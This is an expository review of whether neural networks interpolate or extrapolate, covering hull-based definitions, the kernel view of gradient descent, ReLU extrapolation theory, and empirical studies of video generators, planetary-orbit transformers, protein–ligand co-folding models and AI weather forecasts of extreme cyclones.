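Text has to be converted to numbers before it can have a hull. A simple method gives every position in the text one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word at that position and a 0 for all the others. Each text is then a corner of a many-dimensional solid. As with a cube, no corner lies inside the hull of the other corners, so any text that differs from every training text by even one word is outside their hull. Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for language models under this encoding, but for a trivial reason.

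*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines the line in nearly the same place. The support is the set of word sequences that occurred in training, so interpolation means prediction on those sequences, and extrapolation is graded by the distance δ from them. For each δ, the paper considers all models of a given type that fit the support perfectly and defines extrapolation uncertainty as their worst performance on any sequence within that distance. This uncertainty is zero when δ is zero and increases with δ. If every new prompt is an extrapolation, distinguishing the easy ones from the hard ones requires a measure of distance. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) acknowledges that calling everything extrapolation can make the idea seem banal, but rejects that conclusion.

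A closer equivalent of Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment would compare a language model's internal representations of new prompts with those of its training texts. Two papers from 2026 come close to this comparison but don't make it. *MANAR* (2026) is about attention, the step in which a transformer (the architecture of most language models) mixes information from different words of its input. Standard attention takes weighted averages, so its results stay inside the hull of the vectors it averages. *MANAR* adds a memory to this step, and in image, speech and language models, often more than half of a layer's outputs then fall outside that hull. But this hull is computed from the current input alone, without the training set.

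*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows very small language models through training and maps their responses across an interpolated representation space. In three runs of one model, the map became organised early in training, then grew weaker and more fragmented. The model still responded above the baseline to prompts it had been trained on. At least in models this small, a position between known points in the representation space does not guarantee an orderly response.

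*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that models trained to predict the next word cannot extrapolate beyond the hull of their training examples at all. It advises users not to trust numerical data that a language model generates for configurations outside the hull. Testing this prediction requires choosing a representation. With the word-by-word coding, the claim implies that models fail on practically every new prompt, which they plainly do not. The claim is more plausible for an experiment described by a few physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Many cases would then fall inside the hull, and researchers could compare the errors inside and outside it.

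### Predictions as sums over the training examples

Another argument that networks only interpolate starts from the way they learn. At every step of gradient descent, the standard training method, each example contributes its own push to the weights, and each push also shifts the output at every other input. How far it shifts the output at a new input x depends on whether the outputs at x and at the example xᵢ respond to the same weights in the same way. The measure of this is

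K(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ) · (∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ),

where f is the network's output and the sum is over all its weights wⱼ. Adding up the pushes from the whole of training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

Here f₀ is the output of the untrained network, and eᵢ(t) is the error (the correct answer minus the output) on example i at time t. This version is for squared error.

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) proved a general form of this result in the limit of infinitely small training steps. A kernel machine stores examples and predicts from a weighted sum of their similarities to the new case, measured here by K. Domingos concludes that a deep network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and he doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of the data.

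Practical training uses larger steps, random batches of examples and more elaborate update rules. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to four common training methods, including Adam, one of the most widely used. The extended formula holds for the output averaged over the randomness of training, with a remainder that shrinks as the steps get smaller. It also requires smooth networks. Many networks use ReLU, a function with a kink at zero, and for these the proof covers only the stretches of training between kinks.

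A network can do more than blend the answers it was given, even when its predictions are weighted sums over its training examples. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its output is wx. We train it on one example, with input 1 and correct answer 2. The similarity K(x, 1) is x, and the errors over training add up to 2, so the formula gives f(x) = 2x. At x = 10, the model predicts 20. This prediction is a weighted sum over one training example, as the theorem requires, but it is ten times the only answer in the training set.

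The coefficients in the formula need not be positive or sum to one, as Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, so they do not have to meet the conditions for a convex hull. In Domingos' version, they even depend on the new input. Inputs can be similar in this sense without being close together. Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave all count as near one another, however far apart they are. The similarity measure also changes during training. Guo and colleagues report that ordinary networks consistently do much better than versions that keep the measure from their random starting state. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training leaves the representation unchanged.

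Courtois and colleagues used gradient descent to train two networks, and only one learned the rule for its task. The first received the outline of a shape and had to fill it in. It reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in its training set but failed on unfamiliar ones, and in one example its answer overlapped the correct one by only 51%. The second had an easier version of the task, using a single row of 128 zeros and ones. At each position it had to output whether the number of ones so far was odd, which is how one can tell whether a point on the row is inside the outline. The researchers designed its architecture so that some setting of the weights would solve the task perfectly. After training on 10,000 rows with exactly ten ones each, a sufficiently wide version had learned the rule, and its error on rows with twenty ones was about one in ten million. The formula applies to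 everything gradient descent produces, including both of these networks, so it can't be used to tell which one learned the rule.

The same holds for originality. In a language model, the formula applies to the score of each possible next word, and a proof is a long series of word choices. Each choice can depend on training examples even if neither the series nor the idea behind it appears in any of them. A passage copied word for word would also satisfy the formula.

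Guo and colleagues also use the formula to show where errors remain once training has settled. The remaining error is concentrated in the part of the correct answer that the similarity measure does not capture, because no example can change the output there. Their proof averages the error over the whole distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set. The result therefore describes what a network fails to learn even from unlimited data of the same kind, but does not cover data of a different kind.

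### Directions in which the data do not vary

All these arguments rely on two categories, but Ord uses three, which he defines with a second kind of hull, the affine hull. An affine combination is a weighted sum of points whose weights add up to one but may be negative. The affine hull of a set of points contains all such combinations, so for two points it is the entire line through them, and for three points not on one line it is a plane. Ord calls a prediction interpolation if the new point is in the convex hull, extrapolation if it is outside the convex hull but in the affine hull, and hyperpolation if it is outside the affine hull.

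By this definition, the point at 45° is a hyperpolation. The line through (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains the points whose coordinates add up to 1, but the new point's coordinates add up to 1.41. One more training point elsewhere on the circle would extend the affine hull to the whole plane and make the new point an extrapolation.

The distinction is more natural for text. Suppose the training set contains "red car", "blue car" and "red boat". In the word-by-word coding, "blue boat" equals "blue car" plus "red boat" minus "red car", with weights 1, 1 and −1. This puts "blue boat" outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, so this simple recombination is an extrapolation. "Green boat" contains a word that is not in the training set, so it is a hyperpolation.

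How could anyone predict in a direction along which the data do not vary? Ord's main example is the curve

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

Suppose scientists have measured this curve precisely along a line and want to know how it continues into a plane, with a second coordinate y. Ord replaces the arbitrary-looking constant 400 with y², which gives cos(√(x² + y²)), or cos(r), where r is the distance from the centre. This is a pattern of circular ripples, and the measured curve is its slice at y = −20. Ord prefers this extension because the whole pattern has a simpler formula than the slice.

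Other functions fit the data as well as Ord's ripples do, such as the curve copied unchanged in the y direction, or a ripple pattern centred on the other side of the line, at y = −40. At (0, 0), Ord's ripples have the value 1, the copied curve 0.41, and the mirrored ripples −0.67. As with any unseen input, we can choose between them only by preferring one type of function, but here we have no nearby measurements in the new direction that could correct a bad preference.

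Hyperpolation also depends on the representation. Someone who has realised that only r, the distance from the centre, matters can predict the value at (0, 30) from the existing data, because the measured line also contains points where r is 30. The hard part is thinking of r. Ord sees a close connection between hyperpolation and transformational creativity, a term that Margaret Boden, a philosopher of creativity, uses for creativity that changes the dimensions of a conceptual space.

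Current systems can hyperpolate in some cases. Ord points out that predicting a video from one photograph is hyperpolation in time. Generative models do this well because they trained on videos, in which time varies. The model hyperpolates relative to the photograph, but Ord presumes that it mostly interpolates and extrapolates relative to its training set. The network that learned the odd-and-even rule hyperpolated relative to its training set. Every training row contained ten ones, and any affine combination of such rows also adds up to ten, so the rows with twenty ones were outside the affine hull. The network handled them almost perfectly, though its designers had chosen an architecture to suit the rule.

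The affine hull is as sensitive to noise as the convex hull. If there are more training points than dimensions, a trace of independent noise in every coordinate makes the affine hull fill the whole space, and then nothing counts as hyperpolation. Ord asks whether it matters in practice that a slice has exactly zero thickness, but leaves the question open.

### Both camps can be right

Freeborn thinks that Chollet and Balestriero and colleagues are probably both right, because most predictions of deep networks are close to interpolation on the manifold and are also extrapolations from the convex hull in the original space. A prediction can be both, as the point at 45° shows, which removes much of the apparent disagreement. It also means that neither label predicts whether an answer will be correct. Freeborn adds that networks are probably poor at going beyond the manifold, but that separate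 claim needs evidence about errors.

One of his examples shows how much the answer can depend on the way numbers are coded. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 is between 6 and 8, so the network failed at interpolation. But if each binary digit is a separate input, the last digit is 0 in every training number and 1 in 7, so returning 7 requires hyperpolation.

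The claim that a model is only interpolating is therefore little reassurance about an unchecked output unless the person making it names the representation, chose it before seeing the case, and has reason to think it preserves the differences that matter. The table applies the main definitions to the point at 45°, with training points at 0° and 90°.

| Sense | What decides the matter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
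| Convex hull of the angles | 45 is between 0 and 90 | Interpolation |
| Convex hull in the plane, as in Balestriero and colleagues | The point is 0.29 outside the chord | Extrapolation |
| Position along the manifold, as in Chollet | The point is on the short arc between the training points | Interpolation |
| Ord's definition in flat space | The point is off the line through the training points | Hyperpolation |
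| Support of the process that supplies the cases | Whether that process can produce a point at 45° | Interpolation if it can, extrapolation if not |
| Support as the set of cases seen, as in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* | The point is not one of the two training points | Extrapolation |
| Exact fitting | Whether the model reproduces the two known answers | None, since the new point plays no part |
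| Distance to the nearest training point, as in Bonnasse-Gahot | 0.77 in the plane, or 45° along the circle | A degree of risk instead of a category |

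## What do networks compute outside the range of their training data?

Whether a prediction counts as interpolation depends on how the data is represented, but this label doesn't change a trained network's output. For one common type of network, we can work out by hand roughly what it will output for inputs far from the training examples.

### Straight lines past the last bend

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. With a single input x, a network with one layer of these units computes

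f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ).

The output of each unit has one bend, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, where it changes from zero to a sloping line or back. The graph of the whole network is therefore a chain of straight segments with at most one bend per unit. To the right of the last bend, the units with positive wᵢ stay on and the others stay off, so the slope is constant and equals the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. More layers allow more bends, but the number is still finite, so the output of every ReLU network eventually follows a straight line.

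The last bend could in principle lie far outside the data. Training doesn't change the random starting weights of a unit that outputs zero on every training example, so the unit may switch on somewhere outside the training range. In practice, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the outputs of networks of various depths and widths quickly straighten out. Outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs along each direction from the origin.

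They also proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error. The proof assumes an idealised limit in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. Take any direction v and a point x₀ = tv at distance t along it. For every h > 0,

(f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀)) / h → βᵥ as t → ∞,

where βᵥ is a constant for that direction. To bring the slope within ε of βᵥ, t has to be of order 1/ε. The theorem says nothing about whether βᵥ is the right slope.

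### A parabola fitted between −3 and 3

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of x² on the range from −3 to 3. Suppose a ReLU network fits the function so well that its last segment matches the curve's value of 9 and slope of 6 at x = 3. Beyond that point the network outputs 9 + 6(x − 3), or 6x − 9. The error is x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)², the square of the distance past the edge of the training range.

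| x | 3 | 6 | 10 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value, x² | 9 | 36 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Straight continuation, 6x − 9 | 9 | 27 | 51 | 1,191 |
| Error | 0 | 9 | 49 | 38,809 |

A real network often does slightly worse, because its last segment cuts across the curve instead of touching it at the end. If that segment joins the points at 2.5 and 3, its slope is 5.5, and the output at x = 10 is 47.5.

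More training examples inside the range do not reduce the error outside it. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with twelve units on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends the networks used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places. Even a perfect fit between −3 and 3 would leave the error of (x − 3)² outside, and only examples from beyond the range could reduce it.

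Other kinds of unit fail in other ways. A sigmoid unit levels off at both ends, and a sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on the same parabola flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Many transformers use GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but fitting a symmetric curve normally takes units facing both ways. In their test, 14 of the 15 networks continued in a nearly straight line at both ends instead of flattening. One of their GELU networks gave about 1,100 at x = 200.

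A classifier's outputs cannot grow without limit if they are probabilities. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments on eight datasets in which networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant output as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the one that would minimise the average training error. This failure may be harder to notice than a prediction that keeps growing, because the constant output looks ordinary.

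### When the straight line is right

A ReLU network can extrapolate perfectly if the true function is also made of straight pieces and, according to Rocha and colleagues, meets two conditions. It must have the form Wᵢx + bᵢ on each of a finite number of regions, so that the network can represent it exactly, and all of its bends must lie within the training range. The function |x| meets both conditions if the range extends to both sides of zero, and a trained network continues it with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets the first condition, but training data that covers only three of them contains no information about the other forty-seven.

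The functions x and |x| are equal on positive numbers, so no amount of positive data can determine which one a network should follow below zero. Xu and colleagues prove that a network can extrapolate a linear target, g(x) = β · x, if the possible training inputs include a connected set of points with at least one in every direction from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. In the same idealised limit, f(x) then converges in probability to β · x at every x as the number of examples grows.

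Ordinary linear regression needs less training data than a ReLU network to extrapolate a linear function, because a plane has the same slope everywhere and a few independent points determine it. A ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction, so it needs training data in each direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or restricted inputs to negative values, the networks extrapolated badly even though the target was linear.

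If the true function is curved, a designer can build that kind of curve into the network. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolates a quadratic function well, but a four-layer one does not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

A more useful example is the search for the shortest route through a network of roads. A standard algorithm, Bellman–Ford, repeatedly updates the shortest known distance to each junction u:

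dₖ(u) = minᵥ [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)].

Here dₖ(u) is the shortest distance to u using at most k roads, v runs over the neighbours of u, and w(v, u) is the length of the road between them. Graph neural networks similarly update each point using information from its neighbours. If the designer makes such a network take the minimum over neighbours, the trainable part only has to add two numbers, which is a linear task. Xu and colleagues found that these networks extrapolated well to graphs with unseen sizes, structures and road lengths. Networks that summed over neighbours did not extrapolate well, because their trainable parts had to imitate the minimum.

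They proved that this works for a simpler task, finding the largest number of links at any point of a graph. The theorem covers a one-layer graph network that takes a maximum at the end, again in the idealised limit, and assumes that all points have the same features. The training graphs must also be varied enough that their lists (D, d, D·N, d·n) span all four dimensions, where D and d are the largest and smallest numbers of links at any point of a graph, and N and n are the numbers of points with D and d links. A training set made up only of rings fails this test, because every point on a ring has two links, so the list for a ring of N points is always (2, 2, 2N, 2N).

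Building in the right operation usually requires knowing something about the answer. Xu and colleagues also trained graph networks to predict how objects move under one another's gravity. The networks extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances when they received positions and masses, and better when they also received, for each pair of objects u and v,

mᵥ(xᵥ − xᵤ) / ‖xᵥ − xᵤ‖³.

The new input adds no information to what the network already had. But it is Newton's law of gravitation, up to a constant, so this method would not have helped anyone who did not yet know the law.

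Rocha and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is plausible as a condition for being exactly right at any distance from the training data, but too strong as a condition for being useful. In one of their own exceptions, the true function levels off, and a sigmoid network can stay close to it outside the training data without having learned anything about that region.

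### How far smoothness can carry a model

Models that are only approximately right can also extrapolate if the true function is smooth enough, and their error shrinks as the amount of data grows. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves this and works out how far such a model can extrapolate.

The danger is that small errors inside the range can become enormous outside it. A polynomial of degree n that stays within δ of zero between −1 and 1 can reach about ½δ·ζ(ω)ⁿ at a point ω beyond 1, where

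ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1).

For degree 20 and ω = 1.5, an error of one millionth inside the range can grow to 114 outside it. Extrapolation is therefore stable only if the high-degree parts of the function shrink faster than the error amplification grows.

The theorem considers m training examples drawn uniformly from a cube in which every input lies between −1 and 1. The test cases can come from anywhere in a larger box, where input i lies between −ωᵢ and ωᵢ. The true function must be holomorphic, which means that it extends to complex numbers as a differentiable function. Non-negative numbers bᵢ, with a finite sum, describe how soon this smoothness runs out in each input, and ε is the total allowance. The condition is that, for some p between 0 and 1,

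Σᵢ bᵢ(rᵢ − 1) < ε, with rᵢ = ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1).

The products bᵢrᵢ must also fade quickly enough that their p-th powers have a finite sum, even after each product has been replaced by the largest one from that position onwards. Then there is a family of polynomials whose best least-squares fit has, with high probability, an error anywhere in the box of at most about

C · (m / log⁴m)^(1 − 1/p),

plus a term for noise in the training answers. C depends on the bᵢ, ε, the ωᵢ and p, but not on m.

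With p = ½, the error falls roughly as 1/m, apart from the logarithm. Going 10% beyond the training range in every input requires the bᵢ to add up to less than 0.36ε, and doubling the range requires a sum below 0.02ε. The box can be much longer in some directions if the function becomes smoother in later inputs. Its sides can even grow without limit, but only for inputs that hardly affect the function.

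Adcock and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks with tanh units, which also level off at both ends, but their networks are designed to imitate polynomials. That design matters because x² is holomorphic everywhere, and a ReLU network still misses it by (x − 3)². In one experiment, an ordinary fully connected network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. With more training data, its error on cases shifted outside the training range kept falling, though more slowly than its error on cases like the training ones. The usual bounds for shifted data would not have predicted this, because they add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, which more examples do not reduce.

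Deciding whether the guarantee covers a particular prediction requires knowing the bᵢ, although training does not. If the function is unknown, a set of correct answers inside the cube is not enough to decide this.

### The digit that never changed

The oldest version of this dispute is about rules rather than curves. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued against psychologists who hoped to explain human thought with networks that have no symbols or variables. One of his examples is the task his small network failed, which was to return any number unchanged after seeing only even ones. Given 7, most people would answer 7. But a rule that returns even numbers unchanged and subtracts 1 from odd ones also fits the examples, and it gives 6.

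A simple network that receives the numbers in binary tends towards this second rule, because the last digit is 0 throughout training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it carries, so the weights from the last digit never change. The correct last digit of the output is also always 0, so the weights into that output unit adjust until it gives 0 whatever the other digits are. The other output units learn to copy their digits, but they have separate weights, so their learning doesn't affect the last unit. The network therefore turns 0111 (7) into something like 0110 (6), though the untrained weights from the last digit may add random disturbance.

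Marcus uses the term "training space" for the space covered by the training values of the inputs. Unseen even numbers lie inside it, so a network may handle them well, while odd numbers lie outside. He argued that the networks then popular in psychology could not learn to extend a universal rule beyond this space. He attributed this limit to learning, since weights that copy all four digits exist. In Rocha and colleagues' terms, the network can represent the rule, but the data do not determine it.

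The results of Xu and colleagues support him. Returning the input unchanged is a linear function, the easiest kind for a ReLU network, but their networks failed on linear functions when one input had been constant in training.

Some architectures avoid the problem. If a network processes every digit with the same weights, as a convolutional network does, then copying learned on the first three digits also works on the fourth. Rocha and colleagues describe a network whose external memory stores items separately from the abstract labels its controller uses. It applied learned rules to new items almost perfectly, though only in narrow tasks such as judging whether two items are the same. The odd-and-even network of Courtois and colleagues also went beyond its training space once its designers chose a suitable architecture.

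These successes show that some neural networks can extend a rule in this way. Marcus did not rule this out. He wrote that an architecture that implements operations on variables might escape the limit. His argument still holds for networks that have separate weights for each input. It does not carry over directly to a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position in a text, but it does apply to a vocabulary entry that never occurred in training, because the model has had no chance to learn the numbers that represent it.

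### Balls that change speed

Physical laws make good test cases because a simulator supplies the correct answer at any speed or size. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained video generators on simulated balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. It gave each generator the first three frames of a video, had it produce the rest, and measured the speed of each ball in the generated frames.

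The training sets ranged from 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the models from 22 million to 310 million weights. For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest of these models, trained on the most data, had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range. This was nearly perfect, since the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. For balls whose sizes or speeds were outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models did not reliably reduce it. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433, then 0.328, then 0.358 as the data increased, and a model with 456 million weights did no better.

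The law in this test is simple and linear. At constant speed, the next position is twice the current one minus the previous one. A ReLU network that received the positions as numbers could extrapolate this law correctly if its training data covered enough directions. The video generator received images, in which the law is not linear, and had to infer the positions from them.

Its errors also did not look like straight-line continuation. The model was trained on balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4. When it was given balls moving at speeds between 1 and 2.5, they tended to speed up towards the training range in its videos. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, some slow balls suddenly turned round. The researchers conclude that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. But a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity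 to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so "closest" cannot simply mean closest in velocity. In another test, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. Right after the given frames, the model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 cases.

Kang and colleagues also left gaps inside the training range. A model trained on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 did badly on the speeds in between, where the speeds of its balls drifted towards the fast or the slow training group. With a narrower gap, it handled most of the missing speeds correctly. For collisions, they removed square patches from the space of the two balls' starting speeds. Errors stayed low in patches surrounded by training data and became large outside the convex hull of that data. Being inside the hull therefore predicted success when there were two speeds, but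 in the test with one speed it was not enough when the nearest examples were far away.

These were small models trained only on simple shapes. The survey *World Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about current video generators. They reproduce regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects falling downwards, but nothing in them enforces physical laws.

### Orbits without gravity

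A model can also predict one quantity almost perfectly and fail on another that the same law determines. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

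The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. They repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the formulas did not contain the distance.

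Such a program returns a formula for almost any set of predictions, so the five strange formulas may reflect scattered errors more than five laws inside the model. The result is more convincing because Vafa and colleagues also gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities directly. That model predicted the forces well, and the same program found the correct law every time.

The experiment shows that the transformer's excellent predictions of positions gave no assurance that it would get forces right. The failure does not show that it would get orbits wrong, because a model can predict positions without representing gravity. Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. The new solar systems also came from the same simulation as the training data.

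*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started with an unrelated random set of numbers for each bin. It had to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute the distances needed to calculate gravity.

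Liu and colleagues gave the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions it saw in training, so that small errors did not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get a representation of the force, they also had to restrict how far back the model could look. For small time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

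where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two recent positions are enough to use this formula but usually too few to trace an ellipse, so the model had to find the acceleration.

Liu and colleagues stress that these choices are general and require little knowledge of the law. The people who made them still knew what kind of law to look for, though the choices give the network much less help than Newton's formula would as an input. A network that represents the force correctly on its training orbits also has to get it right closer to the sun than any of those orbits went, where the true force rises steeply, as 1/r².

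## How accurate are scientific models far from their training data?

A simulator always supplies the correct answer for balls and planets. With real data, researchers need a measure of how far a new case is from the training data and an independent way to check the model's answer. Protein chemistry and weather forecasting have both. In materials science, researchers often lack the check because nobody has yet made most of the crystals that models propose.

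### Drug molecules in protein pockets

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket on the surface of a protein. A co-folding model, such as AlphaFold3, takes the protein's sequence and the chemical structure of the smaller molecule, called the ligand. It predicts the protein's shape together with the ligand's pose, meaning its position and orientation in the pocket. These models train on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment.

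In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four cofolding methods (AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1) on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training data ended in September 2021. They counted a predicted pose as correct if it was less than 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) from the experimental one and closely reproduced the contacts between ligand and protein.

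To measure each complex's distance from the training data, the researchers searched for the most similar training complex. They calculated similarity by multiplying the fraction of the pocket the two complexes share by the overlap between their ligands in shape and chemical features. A familiar pocket is therefore not enough for a high score. If 90% of the pocket matches but the ligands overlap by only half, the similarity is 45 out of 100.

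All four models succeeded less often as similarity to their training data fell, and Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses. An average over all cases hides this decline because about 75% of the ligands had a similarity above 50. The share was 87% in PoseBusters, a benchmark that developers commonly use.

Unfamiliar complexes might be harder to predict by any method, so the researchers also tested a physics-based docking program, giving it the true shape of each protein. It did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, which suggests that the unfamiliar complexes are not physically harder. This doesn't make docking the better tool in practice, since nobody has the true shape in advance. In another comparison, the researchers copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. On familiar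 complexes, this came close to AlphaFold3's accuracy when only the ligand's position was scored, although the researchers had used the true pose to choose which complex to copy.

The models usually found the right pocket but mostly failed to place a ligand in an unfamiliar pose within a familiar pocket. Most of the successes at low similarity to the training data involved ligands such as cofactors, helper molecules that appear in many different proteins. The training data contained more than a hundred complexes with similar ligands in other pockets. Without these common ligands, the success rate fell almost linearly as similarity decreased.

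More training data did not change the pattern. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of structures than Boltz-1, which added over 25,000 entries. The extra structures brought some new complexes closer to the training data, but when Škrinjar and colleagues measured similarity to each model's own training data, Boltz-2 was not discernibly more accurate than Boltz-1 on unfamiliar ones.

Co-folding models may do more than memorise their training data. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested them on ligands of Mac1, a coronavirus protein, using only structures determined after the training cutoffs. AlphaFold3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of the experimental pose, and the paper reports accurate poses even for ligands unlike those in training. Copying alone could not easily produce these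 results, but the test covers only one binding pocket, and a pose can pass without making the correct contacts with the protein.

The relevant distance from the training data also depends on what the model predicts, so the same complex can be close for one prediction and far for another. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined predictions of how strongly a ligand binds and found them more accurate when the protein's family was more familiar. Once the analysis accounted for family, similarity between ligands made no significant difference to accuracy.

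### What a confidence score is worth

Co-folding models give each pose a confidence score. A common one, ipTM, estimates the accuracy of the interface between protein and ligand on a scale from 0 to 1. Škrinjar and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect poses and found 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix. A score of 0.9 therefore suggests a correct pose from Chai-1 but an incorrect one from the other three models.

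They then tested these thresholds at each level of similarity, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect poses. Boltz-1's score classified 70% to 90% of its poses correctly, while the other models stayed below 75%. These results did not seem to depend on similarity. Outside such a balanced test, however, incorrect poses are more common far from the training data, so a pose with a high score is more likely to be incorrect there.

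Suppose the score correctly classifies 75% of correct poses and 75% of incorrect ones, both near the training data and far from it. The success rates in the table are invented for illustration.

| Out of 100 poses | Near the training data | Far from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct poses | 80 | 20 |
| Correct poses with a high score | 60 | 15 |
| Incorrect poses with a high score | 5 | 20 |
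| Share of high-scoring poses that are correct | 92% | 43% |

A user who learned to trust high scores on familiar proteins would be wrong more than half the time on unfamiliar ones, even though the score ranks poses equally well for both.

Agreement between a model's repeated predictions is more informative than its confidence scores. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven models, each of which produced 25 poses per complex. In about three-quarters of cases, the 25 poses were all correct or all incorrect, so choosing among them could not help. Overall, the pose with the highest ipTM, a confidence score, was correct 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. *Pyrite* (2026), which comes from a company with its own co-folding model, also finds that the confidence scores of three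 public models rank poses barely better than chance.

Broster and colleagues measured agreement with a score

S = 1 − (1/3N) Σᵢ Σₘ min(δᵢₘ, T)/T,

where N is the number of poses, δᵢₘ is the distance from pose i to its m-th nearest neighbour among the other poses, for m = 1, 2 and 3, and T is 2 ångströms. The score is 1 if all the poses coincide and 0 if no two are within 2 ångströms of each other. Given one complex that a model predicted correctly and one that it did not, the correct one had the higher agreement score in 86.6% of pairs on average, compared with 75.7% for ipTM.

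Agreement among the poses also predicted success better than similarity to the training data did. Users can compute agreement for a new complex, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues' similarity measure requires the experimental pose. But even when all 25 poses lay within half an ångström of one another, 7% were incorrect on average.

### Cyclones stronger than any in training

The protein benchmark compares different complexes, so the docking test was necessary to rule out differences in difficulty. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) instead kept the test storms the same and changed the training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to predict the next six hours, and so on.

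Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which excluded a quarter of the data and roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They then tested the model's forecasts of 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another after removing a random quarter that contained no strong cyclones. They trained each version five times, starting from different random weights.

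For Hurricane Lee in 2023, each version produced 255 forecasts by running its five networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from the two comparison versions went below 970, while every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980. Across the 20 cyclones, that version's typical forecast also barely went below 980. If a cyclone was already stronger than anything in the training data when the forecast began, the model predicted that it would weaken, much as Kang and colleagues' model predicted that slow balls would speed up towards the training range. Neither model simply continued the trend in its starting data.

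The version trained without strong cyclones was as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so its usual test scores did not reveal the problem.

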